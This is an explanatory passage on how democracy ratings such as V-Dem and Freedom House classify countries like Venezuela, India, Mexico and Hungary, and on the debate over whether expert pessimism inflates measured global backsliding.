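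| September 2010: the ruling party loses its supermajority | In December the outgoing legislature passes or changes more than 20 laws, appoints nine judges and grants decree powers |
| December 2015: the opposition wins two thirds of the legislature | The outgoing legislature appoints 13 judges. In 2016 the Supreme Tribunal voids most of the new legislature's laws |

The opposition won outright only in 2007 and 2015. In 2008 government candidates still took 17 states, and in 2010 the ruling party kept its majority of seats. But after all four votes, the government acted within months to reduce the value of the opposition's gains. An observer could have seen this pattern by early 2011, after the first three votes. The pattern also shows that voters' ability to defeat the government in an election is separate from the winners' ability to use the powers of their office. Democracy requires both,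 but the debate often merged them, and an accurate count is evidence only of the first.

In 2015, the opposition alliance won 109 of the 167 seats and allied indigenous candidates won another three, giving them exactly the 112 needed for a two-thirds majority. The alliance had won only about 56 percent of the vote, so the government's own electoral law now favored the opposition. Freedom House's *Venezuela* (2016) called the victory dramatic and kept the country at Partly Free, with 35 points out of 100. After the election, the Supreme Tribunal ended the two-thirds majority by preventing four legislators, three of them from the opposition, from taking their seats.

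### What finally changed observers' minds

In October 2016, the electoral council suspended a campaign to recall Maduro. It also postponed the state and local elections due that December. Until then, the government had held the votes that the constitution required, though on unfair terms. The Supreme Tribunal also took over much of the legislature's role that year, including its review of the national budget.

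Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2017* (2017) moved Venezuela to Not Free, citing the treatment of the legislature. Caracas Chronicles' *Taking the 'Competitive' out of 'Competitive Authoritarianism'* (2017) gave equal weight to the avoided elections. At first sight, the detailed scores support Freedom House's explanation. Venezuela lost two points for the functioning of government, which left it with 0 out of 12, and two for political pluralism. Its score for the electoral process stayed at 5 out of 12, the same as for 2013.

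The scores show that the loss of the legislature was enough to hurt Venezuela's rating, but they cannot show that the blocked elections mattered less. Two of the three questions about the electoral process are about whether the current president and legislators won free and fair elections. Maduro was elected in 2013 and the legislators in 2015, so a blocked recall and a postponed local election were unlikely to lower those scores. The recall may also account for some of the two points for pluralism, since one question in that group is whether the opposition can realistically gain power through elections.

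In 2017 the government held an election for a new constituent assembly. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the assembly took over from the legislature. Freedom House lowered the country's total to 26 points. According to Levitsky and Ziblatt, the new assembly led to wide recognition of Venezuela as an autocracy. This change of opinion, like Freedom House's two changes of status, therefore followed an attack on a legislature. Venezuela's removal from the list of electoral democracies is the main exception. Before 2016, elections more often gave observers a reason to keep their existing verdict, because accurate counts and opposition victories let them regard packed courts and media closures as serious defects in what was still a democracy.

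The vote count was the last part of Venezuela's elections to fail. In August 2017 Smartmatic, which supplied the voting machines, said the official turnout for the constituent assembly election was wrong by at least one million votes. The authorities banned prominent opposition parties and candidates from the 2018 presidential election, for which Freedom House's *Venezuela* (2019) cut the score on the question about the head of government from 2 to 0. In July 2024 the electoral council declared Maduro reelected but never published results for each polling station. The opposition had collected tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. The Carter Center said the election did not meet international standards. An observer who judged Venezuelan democracy only by whether votes were counted accurately would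 have had no clear reason to doubt it before 2017, eight years after Freedom House had removed the country from its list.

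## Borderline countries and rival rules for classifying them

By the end of 2017, few observers still called Venezuela a democracy. Other countries stay close to the line between democracy and autocracy for years, and raters who agree on most of the facts can classify them differently. They may disagree because the measurements are too imprecise to show which side of the line a country is on, or because they use different rules for what makes a country a democracy.

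### The grey zone

V-Dem's scores have uncertainty intervals, so a country just above a cut-off may belong below it. If a country's interval crosses a cut-off, Regimes of the World adds a plus if the country might belong in the next category up, or a minus if it might belong in the next one down. Countries marked this way at the line between democracy and autocracy are in the grey zone.

The typical error in the EDI is about 0.06 for countries such as Poland and South Africa. With the same error, Arden, the invented country from the earlier sections, would be in the grey zone at any EDI between 0.44 and 0.56. If it lost 0.02 a year, it would spend six years there, three as a doubtful democracy and then three as a doubtful autocracy. The minus sign would appear about three years before the change of category, which makes it a useful early warning.

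Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies in 2025. Thirteen of the democracies, including Kenya, Malaysia and Nigeria, have a minus because they may be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies, including Indonesia, Mexico and Zambia, have a plus because they may be democracies. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, with 87 as the best estimate.

The number of democracies would reach either extreme only if every doubtful case on one side of the line were misclassified and every one on the other side were classified correctly. If each of the 21 countries instead had an independent 30 percent chance of belonging on the other side, the number would almost always be between 81 and 90. The full range is more realistic if experts around the world share an error, such as having all become too pessimistic.

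A country that isn't marked as borderline can still be in the wrong category. If the marks are based on V-Dem's 68 percent intervals, a country that narrowly avoids being marked has about a one in six chance of belonging in the neighboring category.

The line between liberal and electoral democracies is at least as blurred. Nine of the 31 liberal democracies have a minus, and ten electoral democracies, including the United States, have a plus. The US LDI fell in 2025 by far more than measurement error could explain, but it is uncertain whether the country is still a liberal democracy.

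The four principal investigators who criticize V-Dem's episode rules also object to these categories, because countries may be quite dissimilar within a category and quite similar across categories. V-Dem's steering committee has not endorsed Regimes of the World, although news reports usually present its labels as V-Dem's judgment.

### India

The V-Dem Institute first classified India as an electoral autocracy in its *Democracy Report 2021*. Its 2020 report had described India as on the verge of losing its status as a democracy, according to Madhyamam's *India slid to 'electoral autocracy' under Modi*. Janata Weekly's *India Is No Longer a Democracy but an 'Electoral Autocracy'* quotes the institute's explanation that India's classification had been "highly uncertain" in 2020, but that with "more and better data" it could now classify India with more certainty as an electoral autocracy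 from 2019.

| Report | India's classification |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | Still a democracy, but highly uncertain |
| 2021 | Electoral autocracy from 2019 |
| 2026 | Electoral autocracy from 2017, no longer in the grey zone |

The last row needs correcting. Nord and colleagues write that India is "classified as an electoral democracy since 2017." This must be a slip, because their own table lists India as an electoral autocracy and the sentence comes from a passage on countries that are now autocracies. It would also make little sense for India to have become a democracy in the middle of a long decline. DT Next's *V-Dem report*, an Indian newspaper editorial, also gives 2017 as the year India became an electoral autocracy.

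When V-Dem changed India's label from democracy to autocracy in 2021, the change seemed two years late, and by the current dates it was four. The 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports each classified India as a democracy in a year that V-Dem now counts as autocratic. The grey zone helped, since V-Dem had used it to publicly mark India as doubtful a year before changing the label.

V-Dem now also dates the start of India's decline to 2009. FactChecker's *How India Is Now An 'Electoral Autocracy' In V-Dem's Report* shows that in 2021 the institute measured the fall from 2013, when India's LDI was 0.57. Nord and colleagues blame Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his party, the BJP, for dismantling Indian democracy, but neither was in power nationally during the first five years of the decline. As in Serbia, either the early losses had other causes or experts now remember those years as worse than they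 seemed at the time.

Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free days before V-Dem's announcement, as the Deccan Herald noted. Partly Free is a much weaker claim than V-Dem's, though many people took the two downgrades as the same finding. A country rated Partly Free has serious gaps in political rights and civil liberties but can still be a democracy.

India's government rejected the Freedom House downgrade as misleading. It pointed out that parties other than the BJP governed many states, after elections run by an independent commission. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, accused the raters of hypocrisy.

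Raters can be hypocritical and still be right, so Jaishankar's charge does little to discredit their ratings. The point about state elections is more serious. One would expect the ruling party in an electoral autocracy to rarely lose, yet the BJP has lost elections in many states. In 2024 it also lost its majority in the national parliament and had to govern with coalition partners. But the V-Dem Institute had based its case on a gradual deterioration in which the government curtailed the freedom of the media, universities and civil society. Opposition victories in the states are evidence that votes still count, but not that a journalist can safely criticize the prime minister.

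The Indian government and V-Dem therefore disagree partly about the facts, such as how much pressure journalists face, and partly about how much that pressure matters if the opposition can still win elections.

### Mexico

V-Dem has classified Mexico as an electoral autocracy since 2024, but adds a plus to the label to show that the country might still be a democracy. Nord and colleagues trace the decline to the 2018 election of Andrés Manuel López Obrador and his party, Morena. Mexico's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 0.207 since 2019. Morena won again in 2024 under Claudia Sheinbaum and now holds the presidency and a legislative majority.

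The best-known complaint concerns the courts. Morena introduced popular elections for judges, and Mexicans first voted in one in June 2025. Latinoamérica21 lists this reform among the causes of Mexico's reclassification. The reform can't have been a direct cause, because the line between democracy and autocracy depends on the EDI and two questions about elections, none of which measures the courts. Mexico was also on the autocratic side by 2024, before the first judicial election. The change of category must come from elections, the press or civil society. Nord and colleagues name Mexico among the worst offenders for media censorship over the past decade.

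Mexico's uncertain classification has a large effect on regional totals because the country has about 20 percent of the population of Latin America and the Caribbean. Classifying it as a democracy rather than an autocracy raises the share of the region's people living in democracies from 71 to 91 percent. Neither figure describes well how much freedom people in the region have, since Mexicans' lives do not change when the country's score moves from 0.51 to 0.49.

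### Waiting for the ruling party to lose

Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, classify countries without expert scores or a grey zone. They count a country as a democracy only if it meets four conditions:

1. Voters elect the chief executive, or elect the body that chooses the chief executive.
2. Voters elect the legislature.
3. More than one party competes.
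4. An incumbent has lost power in an election held under the same rules that brought that incumbent to office.

The fourth condition, the alternation rule, applies to countries where one party keeps winning. The party may be popular and willing to leave office if it loses, or it may hold elections only because it is sure to win them. Outside observers can't tell which is true while the party keeps winning, so Cheibub and colleagues wait until it faces defeat and then use its response as evidence of how it would have responded to defeat earlier.

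| Country | Ruling party's record | What resolved the doubt | How they classify the earlier years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | In office from 1955 | It lost in 1993 and left | Democracy |
| Malaysia | In office from independence in 1957 | After a poor result in 1969, it closed parliament and rewrote the constitution | Dictatorship |
| Mexico | In office from 1929 | It lost in 2000 and left | Dictatorship until 2000 |
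| Botswana | In office from independence in 1966 | Nothing, by 2010 | Dictatorship, marked as a possible error |

Cheibub and colleagues still classify Mexico's earlier years as a dictatorship because, when an incumbent loses, they recode previous governments as democratic only if those governments won under the same electoral rules. In 1996 the ruling party gave up control of the body that runs Mexico's elections, so its defeat in 2000 was not evidence about elections before that reform.

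Waiting for a ruling party to lose can delay a country's classification by decades. In 1992, someone following the rule strictly would have had to call Japan a possible dictatorship, and then reclassify almost four decades of its history a year later. Botswana's ruling party did not lose an election and hand over power until 2024, 58 years after independence. V-Dem's experts could rate Botswana's elections and freedoms without waiting for that defeat.

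A long run of victories does not necessarily show that a party would refuse to accept defeat, because a popular party may win often even if it would accept losing. Suppose an observer initially thinks a party is equally likely to accept or refuse defeat, and that a party that would refuse never loses. If a party that would accept defeat wins half its elections, then after eight straight victories there is only a 0.4 percent probability that the observed party would accept defeat. If such a party is popular enough to win nine elections out of ten, the probability is still 30 percent. The rule is also biased against successful governments, because a democratic government that presides over rapid growth will probably win more elections and so take longer to qualify as democratic.

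The alternation rule is even less useful as a warning of backsliding. India and Mexico have both changed governments through elections, including those that brought the BJP and Morena to office, so they would count as democracies under this rule until the incumbent abolished contested elections. Cheibub and colleagues would then recode the country as a dictatorship from the day that incumbent took office. In Peru, for example, Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 and dissolved Congress in April 1992. Under the rule, 1990 and 1991 count as part of the dictatorship, but coders could not have classified them that way until he dissolved Congress.

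A rule that classifies governments by whether incumbents lose elections would make Hungary democratic in the years that V-Dem calls autocratic. Viktor Orbán lost in 2026 under the electoral system that his party had introduced in 2011 and used to win three elections in a row. If the 2011 law counts as a change of rules, nobody could have classified the governments elected under it until 2026, when Orbán's defeat would make them democratic. If it doesn't count, Hungary was a democracy all along.

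Although the rule delays classification, it leaves much less to opinion. Two people with the same election results should reach the same classification, and a change in political scientists' mood can't affect it. When the classification of past years changes, anyone can name the event responsible. V-Dem's revision of India's date from 2019 to 2017 has no such public explanation.

Cheibub and colleagues claim that their coding involves no subjectivity, which goes a little too far. Someone has to decide whether two sets of electoral rules are the same, as the Hungarian case shows. They also assume that a party's behavior reveals what it would have done decades earlier, but a party that accepts defeat in 2024 might have refused to in 1974.

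"Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited" classifies 11.9 percent of country-years from 1946 to 2008 as dictatorships only because no incumbent had yet lost an election. Many of these are in former Soviet republics such as Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The paper's rule can't classify these cases with confidence, so the dataset marks them, and users can recode them as democracies or leave them out.

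### How often datasets agree on change

*Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes in the Study of Regime Change* (Lueders and Lust, 2017) compared indicators from 13 datasets, including V-Dem, Freedom House, Polity and the one by Cheibub and colleagues. The datasets agree well on how democratic countries are, with an average correlation of about 0.85, but much less on when countries change.

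| Type of change | Average correlation between indicators | Cases that at least one indicator records | Share that all available indicators record in the same year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakdown (democracy to autocracy) | 0.44 | 352 | 5.7% |
| Transition (autocracy to democracy) | 0.46 | 457 | 3.1% |
| Backsliding (a decline on a graded scale) | 0.33 | 1,699 | 8.5% |
| Liberalization (a rise on a graded scale) | 0.40 | 2,335 | 15.3% |

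Different dates explain only part of the disagreement. Lueders and Lust repeated the analysis with a wider, three-year window, counting indicators as agreeing even if one recorded the change two years before another, and their conclusions held. The number of breakdowns since the Second World War also ranges from 49 in one dataset to 109 in another, though the datasets do not cover exactly the same years.

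Indicators are much more likely to agree on a change when there is a coup. For breakdowns between 1950 and 2010, an average of 50 percent of the indicators recorded the change in the same year if there was a successful coup, compared with 18 percent if there was not. For backsliding, the figures were 57 and 41 percent. Elections increased agreement about transitions to democracy but made almost no difference for backsliding. Lueders and Lust suggest that coders, who often rate countries long afterward and with little information, rely on notable events to date a change. Elected governments that dismantle democracy by legal steps rarely provide such an event, so datasets are least likely to agree on these cases.

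It may seem strange that datasets can agree so well on levels and so badly on changes. But this can happen even if they all measure the same thing. Suppose two datasets record the same true level of democracy, each with its own independent errors. Then

correlation of levels = 1 / (1 + e)

correlation of yearly changes = c / (c + 2e(1 − r))

- e is the variance of each dataset's errors, on a scale where the true levels have a variance of 1.
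- c is the variance of the true yearly changes.
- r is the correlation between a dataset's error in one year and its error in the next.

A correlation of 0.85 between levels implies that e is about 0.18. If c is 0.01 and r is 0.95, the correlation between yearly changes is only 0.36. Countries differ greatly from one another but change little from year to year, so an error too small to affect the comparison between Norway and North Korea can easily hide a year's decline in India. The values of c and r are invented, and Lueders and Lust mostly study recorded events rather than the size of yearly changes. Still, the low correlations they report do not prove that the datasets use different concepts of democracy.

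Because of this disagreement, scholars studying what causes backsliding may get different answers depending on which dataset they use. When Lueders and Lust reran the analyses from nine articles in leading journals with other indicators of regime change, the findings often did not hold.

### Which disagreements more data could settle

More data can settle a dispute about measurement. V-Dem, for example, was unsure about India in 2020 and fairly confident a year later. More experts, or better informed ones, would also reduce the number of countries in the grey zone. If countries are spread evenly around the cut-off, halving the errors would leave about ten in the zone instead of 21. A few would always remain, because some countries really are close to the cut-off.

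No amount of data about a borderline country such as India can show where the cut-off for democracy should be, or whether contested elections are enough. Cheibub and colleagues think they are, at least for research, because most theories about the effects of democracy concern elections. They argue that if a definition also includes accountable government, a researcher can no longer ask whether democracy makes governments accountable. V-Dem includes a free press and freedom of association because an election means less if the opposition cannot organize or reach voters. Both definitions are sensible for different purposes.

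Whether Botswana's ruling party would accept defeat was a question of fact, but experts could not observe the answer until the party lost in 2024. Better measurement of past elections would have helped only a little.

A practical way to tell these disputes apart is to ask both sides to rate the same agreed list of facts. If their verdicts still differ, they disagree about concepts or cut-offs. Bogaards and V-Dem would probably still differ on Hungary in 2018. V-Dem makes this easier by publishing its answers question by question, so a reader who cares only about elections can look at those scores alone. Freedom House's seven-point ratings are much harder to interpret. Lueders and Lust found 52 combinations of underlying scores that produced a 2 for political rights and 69 that produced a 3. A country's move from 2 to 3 could therefore reflect any of 3,588 changes, and two countries with the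 same downgrade may have little in common.

Mexico's judicial reform raises both sorts of question. Over the next few years, researchers can count how often the elected judges rule against the government and compare this with their predecessors' record. That would show whether the courts have become less independent, but it would not persuade someone who thinks judges should answer to voters that an independent court is more democratic.

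## Whether experts see decline that is not there

Raters can also report a decline that isn't happening. In April 2024, *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a debate about whether they had been doing so for a decade. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng argued that the evidence for a worldwide decline comes largely from experts' judgments, and that facts anyone can count show little sign of it.

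### What one can count

Little and Meng call a fact objective if several qualified people with the same information would reach the same conclusion about it. By this definition, the winner's share of the vote is objective, but V-Dem's rating of whether an election was free and fair is not. The highest rating allows for irregularities that were "largely unintentional", and experts can disagree about what was intentional. Experts' answers to the same V-Dem question about the same country typically differ from their average by 20 to 25 percent of the scale, or almost one point.

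They concentrate on elections. Leaders who ban parties, control the media or put loyalists in charge of counting votes mostly do it to stay in office, so even subtle manipulation should eventually show up in who wins. They used existing data on elections, parties, term limits and attacks on journalists, and added their own data on constitutional rules.

| What they counted | Trend |
| --- | --- |
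| Whether the ruling party lost the last election | More defeats from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| The winner's share of votes or seats | Falling |
| The ruling party's years in office, capped at 20 | Flat |
| Whether the executive controls every legislative chamber | Over 70 percent of countries before the 1990s, about 55 percent around 2010 |
| Whether opposition parties are legal and voters have a choice | Large improvement in the 1990s, stable since |
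| Suspended elections, broken term limits and boycotts | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Term limits flat, the other two slightly more common |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Another possible sign of backsliding is leaders ignoring term limits. Between 2000 and 2018, incumbents reached the end of their permitted time in office 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes, and attempts did not become more frequent over the period.

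Little and Meng then averaged twelve indicators into an index. After 2000 the index kept rising slowly, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House fell a little. Improvements in some countries could have hidden declines in others, so they also examined democracies and autocracies separately. The index was roughly flat in both groups for twenty years. When they weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but the decline largely disappeared when they left out India and China.

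The decline in the experts' scores is small too. The political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning noted in 2020 that the drop in V-Dem's world average was well within its margin of error. The two sides are therefore arguing about a small difference between world averages. Neither disputes the declines in Hungary and Venezuela.

### Gloomier experts or subtler leaders

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that experts have become more pessimistic. If all of them share a bias, then

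change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the shared bias

Expert bias creates a false trend only if it grows over time, because a constant bias cancels out when scores are compared across years. V-Dem's measurement model corrects for experts who are stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over the years. If all the experts become stricter together, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change.

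Experts may have seen decline that was not there partly because journalists and researchers report more backsliding than they used to. In one dataset, the number of reported events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Experts may also count events they would once have overlooked as serious attacks. Those who live in the United States may have been looking abroad for the problems that worried them at home.

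The second explanation is that leaders have switched to methods that are hard to count. Milan Svolik found that takeovers by elected executives, rather than military coups, rose from about half of all democratic breakdowns in the 1970s to about 90 percent more recently. Little and Meng accept that methods have changed but doubt that this explains the gap. If leaders now face worse consequences for open violations, they should commit fewer violations overall. If they have become better at subtle violations, they should be winning more elections, but they are not.

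That last argument assumes that governments are as popular as before. A government that would have lost by ten points and gains five by controlling television still loses, and its loss looks like a normal defeat in the count. Little and Meng mention this possibility but say they know of no evidence for it. They think pessimism probably explains at least some of the gap.

Their conclusion is narrower than many readers took it to be. They say the evidence isn't strong enough to establish the conventional view that democracy is declining globally, but they don't say that view is wrong. They also believe that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela.

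### How much a flat trend can prove

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues wrote the most detailed reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Several of them help run V-Dem, so they were defending their own data. They count 32 countries whose EDI clearly fell between 2012 and 2022, 11 where it clearly rose, and more than 100 without a significant change.

The rate at which incumbents lose elections could look flat even if governments in the 32 declining countries had become much harder to remove. Suppose incumbents normally lose a third of elections, and that their risk of losing halves in those 32 countries and rises by the same amount in the 11 improving ones. Across all 179 countries, the share of incumbents who lose would fall by only 2 percentage points. With one election per country, chance alone would typically move that share by about 3.5 points. Little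 and Meng could fairly answer that such a change is not the massive global decline described in headlines.

Knutsen and colleagues also argue that the twelve indicators set too low a standard. One gives a legislature the top score if the largest party has less than 75 percent of the seats. The index gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because only four indicators had data for China and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey's best score is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

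In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng answer that they built the index to summarize world trends and that nobody should use it to score a country. This is reasonable, and it also weakens the comparison for Turkey that Baron and colleagues made with the same index. But missing data can distort a world trend as well. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing in 43 percent of country-years, and Knutsen and colleagues found that gaps are more common where the EDI is falling. The world average therefore leaves out some of the countries that are getting worse. Little and Meng reply that most gaps come from dictatorships without elections, for which measures of electoral competition make little sense.

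Counting also takes judgment, such as deciding which party an independent candidate belongs to or which round of an election to use. In one of the main election datasets, two coders agreed in 83 percent of cases on average, but in only 58 percent on the hardest question. Little and Meng point out that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual questions, which research assistants answer, from questions for experts. The difference is one of degree, but it is still useful because two people who check a vote share are far more likely to agree than two who assess the independence of the courts.

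A more serious problem is that a count of attacks on journalists can fall as repression worsens, because a government that has closed the newspapers has fewer journalists left to attack. Freedom House's answer, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, cites 31 journalists murdered in Russia before 2010 and six afterward, when the country's independent media disappeared or moved abroad. In Nicaragua, where the government shut 20 independent news outlets in 2021 and seized newspapers' ink and paper, the same source counted two journalists murdered since 1993 and two in prison.

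Experts and counts roughly agree on elections. Freedom House's average score for the electoral process barely changed after 2005, improving slightly until 2015, while its scores for expression, association and the rule of law fell. Knutsen and colleagues found much the same in V-Dem's data, where questions about elections were the least likely to show a significant decline. If experts had become gloomy about everything, they should have marked elections down too, so this is good evidence against a general gloom. It is not conclusive, because election results limit what an expert can plausibly claim, and there is no similar check on opinions about the press.

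### Predicting the ratings from observable facts

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to separate changes in the facts from changes in the experts' standards. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each index from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares, turnover and the number of consecutive elections, using only data from before 2000, when hardly anyone was talking about backsliding. The model then predicted what the scores for 2000 to 2022 would have been if the raters had kept scoring the same facts the same way.

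The table shows averages for 167 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Year | EDI, actual | EDI, predicted | Freedom House, actual | Freedom House, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The actual EDI starts to fall in 2013 and the predicted one in 2018. The predicted fall is only about 0.01, which is within the model's margin of error. Weitzel and colleagues treat it as evidence that backsliding is real but think "stasis" describes the world better. Little and Meng object that a change this uncertain would not count as evidence in most other research.

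The gap is much wider for Freedom House and grows quickly after 2005, around when the organization increased its analysts from 14 to 23 and reworded several questions and guidelines. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that its scores are probably unreliable for measuring change over time. A country's points before and after 2006 may not reflect the same standard. The published labels can still be used to measure recognition lag, because they show what Freedom House told readers in a given year.

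The model's estimates might also be too favorable. It has no direct measure of press freedom, for instance. Weitzel and colleagues reply that a serious attack on the press should help the ruling party at the next election and so show up in the observable facts, and that if it doesn't, one may ask how much the attack mattered. But the model's estimates are more favorable than V-Dem's for Hungary, India, Turkey and the Philippines, among others. Even Little and Meng accept that democracy declined in Hungary, so for that country at least, the estimates seem to leave out part of what happened.

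### Looking for the pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues looked for bias in the experts themselves by comparing V-Dem's 2019 and 2023 editions to see whether experts had changed their old answers. They argue that if experts were growing gloomier, some should have lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any of the answers that feed into the EDI, and those who did were not consistently more negative.

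This test is weaker than it looks. Suppose an expert on Arden, the invented country from earlier sections, becomes stricter in 2020. If she applies her new standard to every year, Arden's scores fall across the whole record and no false decline appears. If she leaves her old answers alone, Arden seems to get worse in 2020. The false decline arises because she doesn't revise, so one would expect few revisions whether or not the decline is real. The result is better evidence about back-dating. If so few experts change their old answers, V-Dem's new dates for countries such as India and Hungary probably come mostly from newly recruited experts and the yearly recalculation.

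Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether countries' scores have started to move together, as they would if the same mood affected every expert. The scores have not, and their yearly changes now vary more between countries than in the past. This is evidence against a uniform bias, but experts could still be too pessimistic about particular countries that are often in the news.

Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, used 19 waves of surveys from 2017 to 2023 by Bright Line Watch, a group that frequently asks American political scientists and the public to rate democracy. They expected that if alarmed experts were driving the ratings, the most involved ones would be the gloomiest. They found no such pattern:

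- Experts who answered many surveys rated American democracy about the same as those who answered one or two.
- In October 2022, political scientists who did not use Twitter gave American democracy 65 points out of 100. Those who used it without regularly posting about democracy gave 68, and those who posted about democracy at least weekly gave 66.
- In 2023, experts whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries gave higher scores than the others for 12 of 13 countries. Those who had taken part or were willing to do so gave higher scores for all 13. Only 44 of the 544 experts had actually worked for V-Dem.
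- Experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did, and the gap did not shrink.

These comparisons make it unlikely that V-Dem recruits unusually pessimistic people. They provide little evidence about whether the whole profession became more pessimistic, because a shift that affects everyone leaves the differences between experts unchanged. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their surveys began in 2017, after the suspected bias would have started, and mostly concern the United States.

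In a separate study, Nils Weidmann examined whether recent events affect experts' ratings. According to Little and Meng, he did not find that experts who rate countries after particular events are more pessimistic. In their rejoinder, Little and Meng praised all this work but noted that none of it directly tests for a bias that grows over time.

### The experiment with V-Dem's experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt at such a test a year later, in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible. They registered most of their analyses in advance and asked Little and Meng to comment on the design.

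Of the experts surveyed, 88 percent thought that democracy around the world had declined over the past decade, and 68 percent expected it to decline over the next one. Those who were more pessimistic about democracy worldwide also tended to be more pessimistic about it in their own country. But either view could have influenced the other, since someone who watches democracy fail at home may assume that it is doing badly elsewhere too.

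To test whether thinking about the world influences judgments about a country, Marquardt and colleagues randomly chose about half of the experts to answer the question about global democracy first. If it does, these experts should have been gloomier about their own country. All the experts were also asked how the quality of the country's restaurants was changing. On the scale used, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

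| Question about the expert's own country | Global question later | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on judgments of democracy was not statistically significant, but the effect on judgments of restaurants was. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep their view of the world separate from their judgment of the subject they know best. The experiment gives only weak support for this. The two effects do not differ significantly, so the results don't show that experts judge democracy more independently than restaurants. The sample was also small, with an 87 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 but only a 34 percent chance of detecting one of 0.05.

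The order of two questions is a mild influence compared with ten years of alarming news. Marquardt and colleagues say that the treatment could be weak because it gave the experts no new information. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that briefly thinking about the world strongly changes what experts say about their own country.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with their V-Dem ratings. On the questions behind the LDI, the experts' answers fell by an average of 0.03 between about 2012 and 2023, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a question. The change in an expert's answers differed by 0.09 between the most pessimistic and most optimistic views of global trends, and by 0.16 between the same extremes in views of the expert's own country. They conclude that global pessimism plays "a minor role at most."

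Global pessimism plays a minor role relative to the full scale, but the decline it might explain is just as small. The average expert's view of past global trends was 0.18, which is 0.32 below neutral. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.09 gives 0.03, the same as the average fall in the ratings. If the whole correlation came from global pessimism, that pessimism could account for the entire average decline. But some of the influence almost certainly runs the other way, from experts' knowledge of their own countries to their view of the world. Pessimism could still explain a large part of the global decline.

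### What this means for recognition lags

If experts are too gloomy, some early warnings are false alarms. The predictions by Weitzel and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many. Between 2012 and 2022, the actual EDI fell behind the predicted one by 0.046, or just under 0.005 a year. If all of this gap were bias and it affected every country equally, a perfectly stable country would appear to lose 0.005 a year. V-Dem starts an episode of autocratization only when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, so this drift alone would not put the country on its list.

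Slow declines are more vulnerable to this drift. A country that actually lost 0.06 over ten years would appear to have lost slightly more than 0.1, enough for V-Dem to confirm an episode. If Croatia has only just passed that threshold after thirteen years, more than half of its measured loss could be drift. Hungary would stay on the list because its losses are several times larger than this drift could produce. With the same drift, V-Dem would also recognize real declines sooner. A country with a true loss of 0.02 a year would reach the threshold in about four years instead of five.

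Pessimism about a few much-discussed countries could cause larger errors while barely changing the world average. Little and Meng calculate that if experts rated ten countries a fifth of the scale too low, the average for 200 countries would fall by only 0.01. Researchers could not identify those ten countries from global trends and would have to examine each case, as they have done for Hungary.

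If leaders have become subtler, countable indicators show decline later than expert ratings do. Suppose Arden's government closes the main opposition newspaper in 2015 and the next election is in 2018. V-Dem's experts can lower their ratings in January 2016, but a model that relies on election results cannot reflect the damage until 2018, as Weitzel and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the delay to be short because most countries vote regularly. The actual EDI began to fall five years before the predicted one, which is about the length of an electoral cycle and fits this explanation. But the predicted EDI fell so little that the timing could be a coincidence.

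An indicator based on incumbent defeats can improve even as democracy declines. The opposition's victory in Venezuela's 2015 legislative election would have improved such an indicator, and an observer who relied on it would have concluded that democracy was recovering just as the courts stripped the new legislature of its powers.

The evidence does not show whether the decline in the global average is real, a product of expert bias, or some of both. Real decline is much clearer in the countries with the largest losses. A bias that affected all countries equally and was small enough to fit the world averages could not produce a decline as large as Hungary's or Serbia's, and Hungary's legal changes are on record.

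Measuring a growing bias requires data that the bias cannot affect. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss, who faced a similar problem in measuring human rights. Monitors had become better at finding abuses, so governments could appear more abusive even if their behavior had not changed. Fariss built a model that lets standards shift over time, but it requires some variables to which the same standard has always applied.

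V-Dem could do something similar with the vignettes about imaginary cases that its experts already rate. Because the facts in a vignette never change, lower ratings of the same vignette from experts recruited in 2025 than from those recruited in 2015 would mean that standards had risen or that the new recruits were stricter. This comparison would not detect the effect of heavier news coverage, because a vignette gives every expert the same information.

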